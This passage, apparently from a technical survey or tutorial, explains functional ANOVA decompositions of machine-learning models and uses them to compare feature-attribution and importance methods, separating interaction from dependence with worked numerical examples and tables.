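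The marginal decomposition avoids false interactions in linear models, but not in general. Iwasawa and Matsumori give the example f = x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ = U, x₂ = U + V and x₃ = W, where U, V and W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The product x₁x₂ averages to 1, so the main effect of x₃ is x₃. With x₁ and x₃ fixed, f averages to 0 over x₂. Subtracting the main effects then leaves −x₃ as the interaction between x₁ and x₃, even though this term doesn't involve x₁.

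### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

The main argument for baseline and marginal removal is that a feature that the model ignores has no effect. Changing its value never changes the output, so every term that involves it is zero. Conditional removal offers no such guarantee. In an experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues, four normal features had the same correlation with each other, and the target was

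2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

plus a little noise. The fourth feature played no part. They fitted a correctly specified model and explained its output when all four features equal 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula implies these main effects:

| Feature | Baseline at 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
| x₃ | 2 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| x₄ (unused) | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |

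The conditional main effects are nearly the same for the unused feature as for the others. Removing a feature from the full set can instead make a feature the model uses look unimportant. Conditional removal of x₁ lowers the output only from 8 to about 7.86, because the other three features are still available and nearly determine x₁.

Whether it is a mistake to credit an unused feature depends on the question the score is meant to answer. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not postcode, and the two are correlated. A conditional score for postcode measures how much someone could learn about the model's output from an applicant's postcode, which matters to a regulator who suspects indirect discrimination. An applicant who wants to know whether a new address would change the decision needs the baseline or marginal score, which is zero.

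Marginal removal, like partial dependence, runs the model on unrealistic inputs, where the output may be close to arbitrary. A baseline can cause the same problem. Conditional removal avoids it, but the analyst has to know or estimate how the features depend on each other. Fumagalli and colleagues could use the true conditional distributions because they had generated the data themselves. For marginal removal, they averaged over 512 background cases, while a baseline needs only one run of the model for each set of features. They also note that SAGE, a method that scores features by their contribution to a model's performance, uses conditional removal in theory but marginal removal in practice.

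Putting strongly correlated features in the same group can make it easier to choose between marginal and conditional removal. If the groups are independent of each other, both methods give the same result when whole groups are removed, so the analyst only has to choose between them when scoring the members of a group separately.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

Another approach is to state the properties the effects should have and then look for effects that have them. Requiring all the effects to be orthogonal is too strict when features are dependent, because even 3x₁ and x₂ are correlated in the linear example. The generalized functional ANOVA requires only that the effect of a set S be orthogonal to every function of a smaller set inside S. Under this condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, the interaction of x₁ and x₂ must be orthogonal to every function of x₁ alone and of x₂ alone,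 and it must average to zero. It may be correlated with the main effect of x₃, and the main effects may be correlated with each other. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the condition to Charles Stone's 1994 work and credit Jianhua Huang with making it explicit in 1998. In 2007 Hooker recast the decomposition as the optimisation problem of finding the effects that reproduce the model as closely as possible under this constraint.

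The condition removes the false interaction from the linear model. Suppose f is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Subtracting the constant and any two main effects from f leaves an interaction that is also a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Hierarchical orthogonality makes the interaction orthogonal to both parts of this sum, and therefore to itself, so it must be zero. The argument works for any dependence between the features. Applying it to two groups instead of two features leads to the pure interaction between the groups.

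If the features can take every combination of values, the main effects of x₁ + x₂ in this decomposition are unique once they average to zero, because a function of x₁ can equal a function of x₂ only when both are constant. If the features always agree, a main effect of 2x₁ and none for x₂ would fit as well as x₁ and x₂. Iwasawa and Matsumori write that the decomposition is not guaranteed to return x₁ and x₂ as the main effects, which is right in the second case but not in the first.

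The decompositions also differ for f = x₁x₂, with the same normal features and a correlation of ½:

| Decomposition | Constant | Main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 | x₁x₂ + 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5(x₁² − 1) and 0.5(x₂² − 1) | x₁x₂ − 0.5x₁² − 0.5x₂² + 0.5 |
| Generalized | 0.5 | 0.4(x₁² − 1) and 0.4(x₂² − 1) | x₁x₂ − 0.4x₁² − 0.4x₂² + 0.3 |

The marginal main effects are constants that do not average to zero. The conditional main effects are too large because each includes something that the other already covers. In the generalized version, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4(x₁² − 1), and the main effect of x₂ averages to 0.1(x₁² − 1) given x₁. Together they equal 0.5(x₁² − 1), the conditional main effect of x₁. The interaction accounts for 36% of the variance, compared with all of it if the features were independent. The share is smaller here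 because the product of two features that tend to move together behaves partly like a square, which a function of one feature can reproduce.

There are two drawbacks. First, the variance still doesn't split into a separate share for each effect. In the linear example, the main effects have variances of 9 and 1, and the remaining 3 units come from their covariance, which can't be attributed to either feature alone. Second, the effects depend on each other, so the analyst has to solve for all of them together instead of computing each one from a few averages.

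### Purification

Some models are already sums of main effects and interactions, but their terms violate the orthogonality conditions. Tree ensembles can be written this way, with each interaction as a table of values. The purification algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues moves weight from the interactions to lower-order effects without changing the model's output.

For two features, the algorithm computes the average of each row of the interaction table, weighting the cells by their probabilities. It subtracts this average from each cell in the row and adds it to the main effect of the row feature. Then it does the same for the columns. Correcting the columns can move the row averages away from zero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the averages are close to zero.

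For example, suppose the output is 1 if two binary features are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and the features agree in 80% of cases. At the start, the interaction table contains the entire output.

| x₁, x₂ | Probability | Interaction at the start | After the first row step | After the first column step | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.4 |
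| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.64 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The row for x₁ = 1 initially averages (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1)/0.5 = 0.8, so 0.8 moves to the main effect of x₁. In the limit, the interaction is small in the common cells and large in the rare ones. If the cells were equally likely, it would have the same size in all four.

The probabilities therefore matter as much as the model, and the analyst has to know them. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement as a limitation of purification, along with its restriction to tree ensembles. The paper also discusses TreeHFD, a 2025 algorithm by Clément Bénard that estimates the decomposition directly from a sample. The algorithm works only for shallow trees and assumes that every leaf contains some data.

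### Explicit formulas for categorical features

For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues replace the repeated corrections with a formula that works for any black-box model. With two yes/no features, the interaction must be a multiple of

φ(x₁, x₂) = s(x₁, x₂) / p(x₁, x₂),

where s is +1 if the features agree and −1 if they differ, and p is the probability of the combination. To see why φ is orthogonal to every function g of x₁ alone, write out the average of φ·g. The probability that weights each cell cancels the p in the denominator, which leaves the sum of s·g over the four cells. For each value of x₁, the two cells have opposite signs and the same g, so they cancel.

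The multiple is f(0,0) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(1,1), divided by the sum of 1/p over the four cells. In the example, it is 1/(2.5 + 10 + 10 + 2.5) = 0.04. Multiplying φ by 0.04 gives 0.1 in the common cells and −0.4 in the rare ones, the same values that purification converges to.

For larger sets and more categories, the numerator is a product with one factor per feature. The factor is +1 for a chosen category, −1 for the last category and 0 for any other category. The denominator is the probability of the observed values of the features in the set. The coefficients solve a system of linear equations with one unknown for each possible combination of categories. This is practical for up to roughly 10,000 combinations. In two tests, the full decomposition took half a second for 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for 12,960.

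The decomposition is unique if every combination of feature values can occur. Real data often don't meet this condition, since some combinations are impossible and a finite sample misses many others. Suppose that two yes/no features are never both 1. Only three cases are then possible, and a constant and two main effects can reproduce any function on them. The interaction function φ is therefore redundant, and it no longer averages to zero because one of its four cells is missing.

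To deal with such data, Ferrere and colleagues consider possible terms in a fixed order, starting with the constant and the main effects, and keep a term only if the earlier ones cannot reproduce it. This favours simple explanations, but when features are redundant, the order determines which feature gets credit. In one test, the model was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and x₃ always equalled x₂. The procedure selected no term with x₃. In the reverse order, it would have left out x₂ instead. If x₂ and x₃ belong to the same group, the choice doesn't affect the group's effects, which is another reason to group near-duplicates.

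How far the simple terms go depends on the task:

| Model and data | Observed cases | Variance due to main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | about 100% |
| Network that recognises digits from black-or-white pixels | 60,000 | 54% |
| Random forest for the game Connect-4 | 67,000 | 45% |
| Transformer that classifies poker hands | 25,000 | 0.3% |

The poker result makes sense because a single card reveals almost nothing about whether the hand contains a pair or a straight. For the digits, adding interactions between neighbouring pixels raised the share to 86%. This required 10,000 terms and 15 minutes of computation.

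### An explicit basis for continuous features

Ferrere and colleagues extend the approach to continuous features in their second paper. Stone, Huang and Hooker had established when the decomposition exists and is unique, but nobody had written down the functions from which one could build each effect. For features scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the new building blocks for a set S are

ξ_S(x) = (product of one polynomial per feature in S) / p_S(x_S),

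up to a constant factor, where p_S is the joint density of the features in S. The polynomials are Legendre polynomials of degree one or higher, which integrate to zero between −1 and 1. The density in the denominator cancels the density in the average, as in the categorical case, and integrating over any feature outside the smaller set then gives zero.

Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in these building blocks. A small change in the function changes the expansion's coefficients only slightly. If the features are independent, the expansion is the classical functional ANOVA.

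The proof assumes that the features fill a bounded box and that their joint density has a finite upper limit and a lower limit above zero. Every combination of values in the box must therefore be possible, even an improbable one such as a two-year-old with an adult's height. Exact duplicates violate these assumptions, and so do normally distributed features, which are unbounded. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the decomposition still exists for the normally distributed features above.

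In practice, the analyst has to estimate the densities and cut off the infinite expansion. Ten features require 1,176 coefficients if the expansion includes effects of at most two features and polynomials up to degree five in each feature. Effects of three features would add another 15,000. On six tabular data sets, Ferrere and colleagues used main effects alone or main effects and pairs, and still reproduced at least 85% of the variance of every model's output. They present the estimator as a proof of concept and don't analyse its statistical error. A good fit to the total output doesn't prove that the individual effects are accurate, because errors in correlated effects can offset each other.

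### Every decomposition has its own way of removing features

The baseline, marginal and conditional decompositions each start from a rule for removing features, while the generalized functional ANOVA starts from an orthogonality condition. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show that both approaches can be described using removal operators. A removal operator turns f into a function that does not depend on the removed features, and it leaves f unchanged when no features are removed. They construct the canonical additive decomposition from any family of such operators and prove that every valid additive decomposition can be constructed this way.

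Any set of effects that add up to f gives a removal rule, in which removing a set of features means deleting every effect that involves at least one of them. What remains doesn't depend on the removed features, and removing nothing returns f. The usual method then recovers the original effects, because the output with only S known is the sum of the effects of all subsets of S, and subtracting those of the proper subsets leaves f_S.

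Choosing a removal method also determines what counts as an interaction, and vice versa. Gevaert and Saeys apply this correspondence to a large class of attribution methods, including Shapley-based ones. They describe each method by the behaviour it explains (such as the output or the loss), its decomposition, and the weights that turn the results into scores. If two methods disagree, an analyst can check which of the three differs.

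However, the theorem does not show which decomposition is best, since even the deliberately useless one in Molnar's textbook has a matching removal rule. To choose one, analysts still need conditions such as hierarchical orthogonality, or a reason to prefer one kind of removal.

### Comparing two populations

All these decompositions, except those with a fixed baseline, depend on the feature distribution as well as the model. This is a problem when comparing two populations. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson et al., 2025) considers two hospitals with different death rates. The hospitals may treat different patients, or similar patients may fare differently in each. Economists separate these explanations with the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which assumes a linear relationship between patients' characteristics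 and outcomes. A natural extension to nonlinear models is to compute a functional ANOVA for each hospital, averaging over the same patients in both cases, and then compare the effects one by one.

If both hospitals have the same relationship between characteristics and outcomes, all of these comparisons should give zero. Quintero and colleagues show that they can be nonzero even for f = x₁ + x₂ with independent features. Let x₁ have mean 0 in the first population and mean μ in the second, and let x₂ have mean 0 in both. The main effect of x₁ is then x₁ in the first population and x₁ − μ in the second. Averaged over the first population, the two main effects differ by −μ, so the method reports a difference in the relationship even though only the patients differ.

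The constant differs by +μ in the same example. In general, the errors cancel across all the effects, including the constant, because the effects add up to the same function in both populations. The overall split between patients and care is therefore still correct, but the decomposition divides the part due to care incorrectly among the features.

Quintero and colleagues prove that functional ANOVA avoids such errors for every function only if the two feature distributions are identical. But for a sum of single-feature terms with independent features, each term only needs to have the same mean in both populations, so a difference in the variance of x₁ would not cause an error for x₁ + x₂. Even this condition is hard to meet when comparing two hospitals or two cities. Accumulated local effects, a method that adds up the average effects of small changes in a feature, can produce the same kind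 of error.

For discrete features, Quintero and colleagues show under smoothness conditions that a decomposition is always safe only if it ignores the feature distribution. Hooker's early version of functional ANOVA does this by weighting all inputs equally, but inputs that never occur then count as much as the rest. Quintero and colleagues see a conflict, because depending on the data makes a decomposition sensible for one population but unreliable for comparing two. One way around this is to use a single reference distribution for both populations, such as the pooled data. Identical models then have identical effects, although the effects no longer average to zero within each population.

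A similar problem affects comparisons of variance shares. Suppose the features in the running example are still +1 or −1 with equal probability, but in a second population x₁ and x₂ agree in 75% of cases, which gives them a correlation of ½. Group B is still independent of group A, so the group-level decomposition still works. But x₁x₂ now averages ½ instead of 0, so the term 6x₁x₂x₃ contributes 3x₃ to the effect of B alone.

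| | x₁ and x₂ independent | x₁ and x₂ correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of B alone | x₃ | 4x₃ |
| Share of variance inside A | 5% | 6% |
| Share of variance inside B | 2% | 32% |
| Share of variance between A and B | 93% | 62% |

The model and the distribution of x₃ are the same in both columns. B's share has risen from 2% to 32% only because the two features in the other group have become correlated.

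## Telling interaction between two groups from dependence between them

Two groups of features together can predict an outcome better or worse than their separate contributions suggest. Either an interaction or dependence between the groups can cause this, and the two effects can cancel out. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show how to separate them. They want to learn about the data rather than about a particular model, so they study how well the best possible model could predict a target Y, such as the price of a house, from the features.

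### Predictive power and cooperative impact

The predictive power of a group A is the variance of Y that the group explains:

v(A) = Var(E[Y | X_A]).

Here E[Y | X_A] is the prediction of Y from the features in A alone that has the smallest mean squared error. Equivalently, v(A) is how much this prediction reduces that error compared with predicting the same value for every case. An analyst can estimate v(A) by training a model on only the features in A and measuring its error on new data.

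The cooperative impact of two groups is their joint power minus the sum of their separate powers:

Ψ(A, B) = v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B).

If the groups are independent, the cooperative impact Ψ is the variance of the between-group interaction. In the running example, with the model's output as the target, it is 43 − 2 − 1 = 40. This equality can fail when the groups are dependent. If A and B are two sensors that always agree, each one explains everything the pair explains, so Ψ is negative even though they don't interact.

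### Two cases with the same scores

Negative and positive contributions can hide each other completely. Let x₁ and x₂ be jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂.

König and colleagues compare a plain case, with c = 0 and independent features, with a mixed case, where c = √6 and the features have correlation ½.

In the mixed case, x₁ + x₂ has variance 3 and √6·x₁x₂ has variance 6 × 1.25 = 7.5. The two parts are uncorrelated, so Y has variance 10.5. Given only x₁, the expected value of x₂ is x₁/2, so the best prediction of Y is 1.5x₁ + (√6/2)x₁². Its variance is 2.25 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.25, because the square of a standard normal variable has variance 2. By symmetry, x₂ alone also explains 5.25 of the variance.

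| | Plain case | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Power of x₁ | 1 (50%) | 5.25 (50%) |
| Power of x₂ | 1 (50%) | 5.25 (50%) |
| Power of both | 2 (100%) | 10.5 (100%) |
| Cooperative impact | 0 | 0 |

The shares are identical, although the plain case has neither interaction nor dependence and the mixed case has both. Any method that uses only these shares, including the Shapley value, therefore gives the same result for both cases. Separating interaction from dependence requires other information about how Y depends on the features.

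### The best groupwise additive approximation

The missing information comes from a model that cannot represent interactions between the groups. Let f be the best possible predictor of Y from all the features. Let g be the best groupwise additive approximation, which is the function of the form g_A(x_A) + g_B(x_B) closest to f in mean squared error. It may contain any interaction within A or within B. König and colleagues define the pure interaction between the groups as the residual, h = f − g.

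The residual averages to zero given the values of either group: E[h | X_A] = 0 and E[h | X_B] = 0. Suppose the average of h given X_A were a non-zero function m of the features in A. Adding m to g_A would keep the approximation groupwise additive and reduce its mean squared error by the average of m², so g would not be the best approximation. The converse also holds, for the same reason as with independent groups. For two single features, h is the pure interaction that Lengerich and colleagues define, and it corresponds to the interaction in the generalized functional ANOVA.

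The earlier decomposition of x₁x₂ at a correlation of ½ carries over to the mixed case, because the other terms are already additive. The best additive approximation is therefore, up to a constant,

g = x₁ + 0.4√6·x₁² + x₂ + 0.4√6·x₂²,

and the pure interaction is

h = √6·(x₁x₂ − 0.4x₁² − 0.4x₂² + 0.3).

As before, this is 36% of the variance of the product term, which comes to 0.36 × 7.5 = 2.70.

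In practice f is unknown, but fitting the groupwise additive model directly to Y gives the same g. The residual Y − f is uncorrelated with every function of the features, so it does not affect which approximation is closest. The variance of h is then the difference in predictive power between the full model and the groupwise additive one, which an analyst can estimate on test data. The estimate can be negative if the full model overfits and predicts new cases less well than the additive one.

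Finding the pure interaction thus requires one model in addition to the full one. The complete analysis requires three additional models, because v(A) and v(B) each require one too. This number does not grow with the size of the groups. König and colleagues use explainable boosting machines, additive models that let the analyst specify which features may interact.

### Splitting the cooperative impact

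The main theorem of König and colleagues splits the cooperative impact into two parts:

Ψ(A, B) = Var(h) − Dep(A, B),

where the dependence term is

Dep(A, B) = Var(E[g_A | X_B]) + Var(E[g_B | X_A]) + 2Cov(g_A, g_B).

The proof compares three variances. Because h is orthogonal to g_A and g_B, the joint power is

v(A ∪ B) = Var(g_A) + Var(g_B) + 2Cov(g_A, g_B) + Var(h).

With only A known, h averages to zero and the best prediction is g_A + E[g_B | X_A], so

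v(A) = Var(g_A) + Var(E[g_B | X_A]) + 2Cov(g_A, g_B).

The formula for v(B) is the same with the groups swapped. Subtracting v(A) and v(B) from the joint power gives the theorem. The covariance has a minus sign because v(A) and v(B) each include it in full, while the joint power includes it only once.

The first two terms of Dep make up the cross-predictability, which measures how much of each group's contribution can be predicted from the other group. It is never negative, so it can only lower the cooperative impact. The covariance term is positive if feature values that tend to occur together push Y in the same direction, and negative if they push it in opposite directions.

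In the mixed case, the expected contribution of x₁ given x₂ is 0.5x₂ + 0.1√6·x₂², up to a constant. Its variance is 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37. Swapping the features gives the same variance, so the cross-predictability is 2 × 0.37 = 0.74. The covariance of the two contributions is 0.5 from the linear parts plus 0.48 from the squares, so twice the covariance is 1.96.

| Part | Variance | Share of the total, 10.5 |
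|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | 2.70 | 26% |
| Cross-predictability | 0.74 | 7% |
| Covariance term | 1.96 | 19% |
| Dependence term (sum of the previous two) | 2.70 | 26% |
| Cooperative impact | 0 | 0% |

At a correlation of ½, the cooperative impact is c²/4 − 1.5, so the cancellation is exact only when c = √6. The impact is negative for weaker interactions and positive for stronger ones.

Knowing the correlation between the features as well as all the predictive powers would still not be enough to determine the size of the pure interaction. König and colleagues construct three targets from the same two normal features, again with a correlation of ½. For each target, x₁ alone explains about 70% of the variance, x₂ alone explains about 30%, and the two together explain all of it. Yet the formulas above give pure interactions of 0%, 10% and 27% of the variance for the three targets.

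### When dependence helps prediction

Dependence does not always make groups redundant. König and colleagues illustrate this with exam results and pairs of yes/no features, each of which is true for half of the students:

- **Homework and study:** Students earn 4 points for doing their homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. The two features agree for 75% of students.
- **Homework and review:** Students earn 4 points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session. The features agree for only 25%, because students who skip the homework tend to attend the session.
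- **Homework or study:** Students earn 8 points for doing at least one of homework and ten hours' study, but no more for doing both. The features again agree for 75%.

| | Homework and study | Homework and review | Homework or study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate powers | 9 and 9 | 2.25 and 0 | 9 and 9 |
| Joint power | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Cooperative impact | −6 | 0.75 | −3 |
| Pure interaction | 0 | 0 | 3 |
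| Cross-predictability | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Covariance term | 4 | −2 | 4 |

In the second column, attendance at the review session does not help predict the score by itself. Attendees gain 2 points from the session, but only a quarter of them did the homework, compared with three quarters of the others, so both groups average 3 points. Attendance becomes informative once the homework is known. In linear regression, statisticians call this pattern suppression or enhancement. The features are more useful together than separately, but they do not interact, because their points add up.

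The third column shows the opposite risk. A reader could take the negative cooperative impact as a sign of redundancy alone, but the interaction accounts for a fifth of the variance.

Strongly correlated features can also have a dependence term of zero. In another example by König and colleagues, two features are two-digit numbers with the same random first digit and independent last digits, and the target Y is the sum of the last digits. The features have a correlation of 0.99, but the first digit they share doesn't affect Y. The dependence term is zero because it counts only the dependence between the features' contributions to Y.

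### House prices and wine

König and colleagues apply the decomposition to two data sets, each time comparing one feature with all the others. They start from the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score, which is the predictive power lost by removing a feature. This score is the sum of the feature's standalone power and its cooperative impact with the other features, and the theorem splits that impact into an interaction part and a dependence part. They average the results over ten training-test splits. The calculations took about ten minutes per data set on a laptop.

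The first data set contains 20,433 Californian districts, and the target is the median house price in 1990. Longitude and latitude have the highest LOCO scores, but each is of limited use alone. Most of each score comes from interaction, since a location requires both coordinates. Proximity to the ocean and income are useful predictors on their own, but they have low scores because other features can largely replace them. The coordinates, for instance, determine how far a district is from the ocean. This result is a reason to put longitude and latitude in a single "location" group, whose predictive power would then include their interaction with each other.

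The second data set has quality ratings and ten chemical and physical measurements for 6,496 wines. Density and residual sugar have the highest LOCO scores. Residual sugar predicts almost nothing alone, and its score comes mainly from dependence that helps prediction, as in the review-session example. Citric acid is one of the best standalone predictors, but it appears irrelevant under LOCO because it shares most of its contribution with volatile acidity.

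König and colleagues check this explanation against the data. Sugar makes wine denser, and the two features have a correlation of 0.55. Quality has a correlation of −0.30 with density and −0.03 with sugar. But within six bands of wines with similar density, the correlation between sugar and quality averages +0.17. Within bands of similar sugar content, the correlation between density and quality strengthens to −0.36. The two features therefore have opposite effects, which partly hide each other in the overall correlations.

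If we assume a linear model, we can calculate the size of this effect from the three overall correlations. Density alone explains 9.0% of the variance in quality, sugar alone explains 0.1%, and the two together explain 11.6%. A linear model has no interactions, so the 2.5 percentage points beyond the sum of the separate figures come entirely from dependence.

König and colleagues find the same patterns when they decompose SAGE values, which average a feature's contribution over different sets of other features. This decomposition is much slower, taking about an hour and a half per data set with 100 random orders of the features.

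### Interaction and synergy

Other researchers draw a different distinction, dividing cooperation into redundancy and synergy. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called Hi-Fi. For each feature, it searches for the set of other features to which adding this feature improves prediction least, and the set to which adding it improves prediction most. The smallest gain is the feature's unique contribution. Redundancy is the gain from the feature alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from the feature alone.

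Their test target is a₁ + b₁ + c + d₁d₂ plus a little noise. The model does not receive a₁ and b₁, only two correlates of each: a₂ and a₃, which are negatively correlated with each other, and b₂ and b₃, which are positively correlated. If all the variables have mean 0 and variance 1 and the four parts of the target are independent, the stated correlations imply these results for each pair:

| Pair | Separate powers | Joint power | Pure interaction | Dependence term | Cooperation according to Hi-Fi |
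|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂, a₃ | 0.25 and 0.09 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.31 | Synergy |
| b₂, b₃ | 0.25 and 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | Redundancy |
| d₁, d₂ | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Synergy |

Hi-Fi puts the first and third pairs in the same category, although only the third interacts. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues point out this difference, but object that the dependence term of König and colleagues mixes redundancy with synergy. This matters when one of the groups is large, because a feature might be redundant with one member of that group and gain from its dependence on another, which could leave the dependence term near zero. Hi-Fi also identifies the features responsible, whereas König and colleagues have to analyse pairs to find them. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

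They also analysed the wine data with linear regression and found synergy between density and residual sugar. Their model could not contain an interaction, so this synergy must come from dependence, which agrees with König and colleagues' explanation.

Hi-Fi cannot distinguish the plain case from the mixed case, even with more data or a better search, because it uses only the predictive power of different sets of features. In both cases, each feature explains an additional 50% of the variance whether it enters first or second, so Hi-Fi would classify each contribution as entirely unique.

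*InstaSHAP* (2025) instead labels an interaction between correlated features as synergistic or redundant by the sign of a covariance term. A single label cannot describe a mixture either. If the effects come from the conditional decomposition, the covariance in the mixed case is negative, so the label would be "redundant" even though the case includes a pure interaction.

### Limits of the decomposition

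The theorem applies to squared error, because the proof relies on variances and orthogonality. For cross-entropy, a loss common in classification, the cooperative impact becomes interaction information. Dividing interaction information into redundancy and synergy is the subject of a separate field, partial information decomposition.

The method also compares only two groups at a time. With three or more groups, an analyst can compare one group with all the others combined, but the result does not show which of the others it interacts with. Comparing pairs while ignoring the remaining groups can miss an interaction, as with the pairwise H-statistic. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a target that is 1 if an odd number of three fair binary features are 1. Every pairwise comparison gives zero interaction, but when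 one feature is compared with the other two combined, interaction accounts for 100% of the variance. Omitting features can also create interactions. In the wine data, interactions play a larger role in the pairwise comparisons than in the comparisons with all the other features, because they capture effects that the omitted features would otherwise explain.

When one group partly or fully determines the other, g_A and g_B may not be unique. Suppose Y = x₁ + x₂, where the two features are identical and have variance 1. The contributions x₁ and x₂ give a cross-predictability of 2 and a covariance term of 2, while the equally valid contributions 2x₁ and 0 give 4 and 0. The dependence term is 4 in both cases, so the choice of contributions changes how dependence divides into cross-predictability and covariance, but not the split between interaction and dependence.

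The method trains new models on subsets of the features, so it measures what a model could learn from the data. Aghilar and colleagues distinguish this from what a deployed model uses, and they adapt Hi-Fi to a fixed model by using marginal removal instead of retraining. One can also keep the decomposition of König and colleagues and use the fixed model's output as Y. The pure interaction is then a property of that model on the given data, but, as with conditional removal, a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit.

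The pure interaction depends on the distribution of the features as well as on the function. For f = x₁x₂ with standard normal features, the pure interaction's share of the variance falls from 36% at a correlation of ½ to 1% at a correlation of 0.9. A small pure interaction therefore does not guarantee that the groups will continue to act separately in other data. The best additive approximation fitted at a correlation of 0.9 has a mean squared error of 2.8 when applied to independent features, nearly three times the error from predicting zero for every case.

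## How importance scores count an interaction between groups

A group's importance score can leave out its interactions with other groups, include a share of them, or include them in full. Writing each score as a sum of dividends makes these choices easy to compare.

### Dividends

The dividend of a set of features, its joint contribution beyond that of any smaller set, follows from the value function v by subtraction:

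δ(S) = v(S) − Σ δ(T), summed over all the smaller sets T inside S, including the empty set.

For two features i and j, the interaction is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) point out in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that the same construction is known as the Möbius inverse in combinatorics and the Harsanyi dividend in game theory.

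In the running example at (1, 1, 1), the dividends are:

| Set | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Dividend δ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The bottom row reproduces the terms of the formula, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃. For a single prediction, the dividend of every set equals its effect, because v(S) is m_S(x_S) and functional ANOVA obtains the effects from m_S by the same subtraction. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for baseline, marginal and conditional removal, without requiring independent features.

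If v measures something else, the dividends are still defined, but they are no longer effects of the model. For example, when v is predictive power, the dividend of two features is their cooperative impact, which can be negative when the features are redundant, even if they don't interact.

### Sharing each dividend equally

The dividends of all the sets inside S add up to v(S). One can therefore think of each dividend as a bonus that falls due as soon as every member of its set is present. In Shapley's random line-up, the last member to enter collects the whole bonus. All the members are equally likely to be last, so on average each of them receives an equal share:

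φᵢ = Σ δ(S) / |S|, summed over all the sets S that contain feature i.

For x₁ this gives 1 + 2/2 + 6/3 = 4, the same value as averaging over the six orders.

The argument also works with groups as the players. The dividend of A is then 2, that of B is 1, and that of the pair is 2 + 6 = 8. Each group receives half of the 8, which gives the same group Shapley values as before, 6 for A and 5 for B. (The split is by group and not by feature, which is why the values of A's members add up to 7 instead of 6.)

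A feature's equal share of an interaction can cancel its main effect. Hiabu and colleagues give an example with SHAP, a widely used method that applies the Shapley value to single predictions. The function is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. With marginal removal, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. Its SHAP value is therefore zero, the same as for a feature that the model ignores.

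Negative dividends can also reverse a ranking. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, consider eight yes/no features and the function

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

With a baseline of 0 for every feature, setting x₈ to 1 raises the output by 7, while setting x₄ to 1 raises it by only 4. But when all eight features equal 1, x₈ has a Shapley value of 2.5 and x₄ has 3.25, because x₅, x₆ and x₇ can almost replace x₈. Chang and colleagues think this undervalues x₈ and propose counting only the positive interactions, which gives x₈ a score of 7 and x₄ a score of 4. However, these scores no longer divide up the output, which is 11, because all eight add up to 32. Whether 2.5 is too low depends on whether x₈ should get credit for something that other features could have done nearly as well.

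### Three scores for one group

In terms of dividends, a group's pure effect (when it enters first) and full effect (when it enters last) are:

- Pure effect: v(G) − v(∅), the sum of the dividends of all non-empty sets inside G.
- Full effect: v(all) − v(−G), the sum of the dividends of all sets with at least one member in G.

The group Shapley value also includes every dividend inside G, but only a share of those that G has in common with other groups. In the running example, the scores are:

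| Score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Group Shapley value | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Full effect | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The pure effects sum to 3, which is 8 less than the total of 11, because they omit the interaction between the groups. The full effects sum to 19, which is 8 more than the total, because they count the interaction twice. Closed Sobol' indices omit the interaction in the same way, and total Sobol' indices also count it twice.

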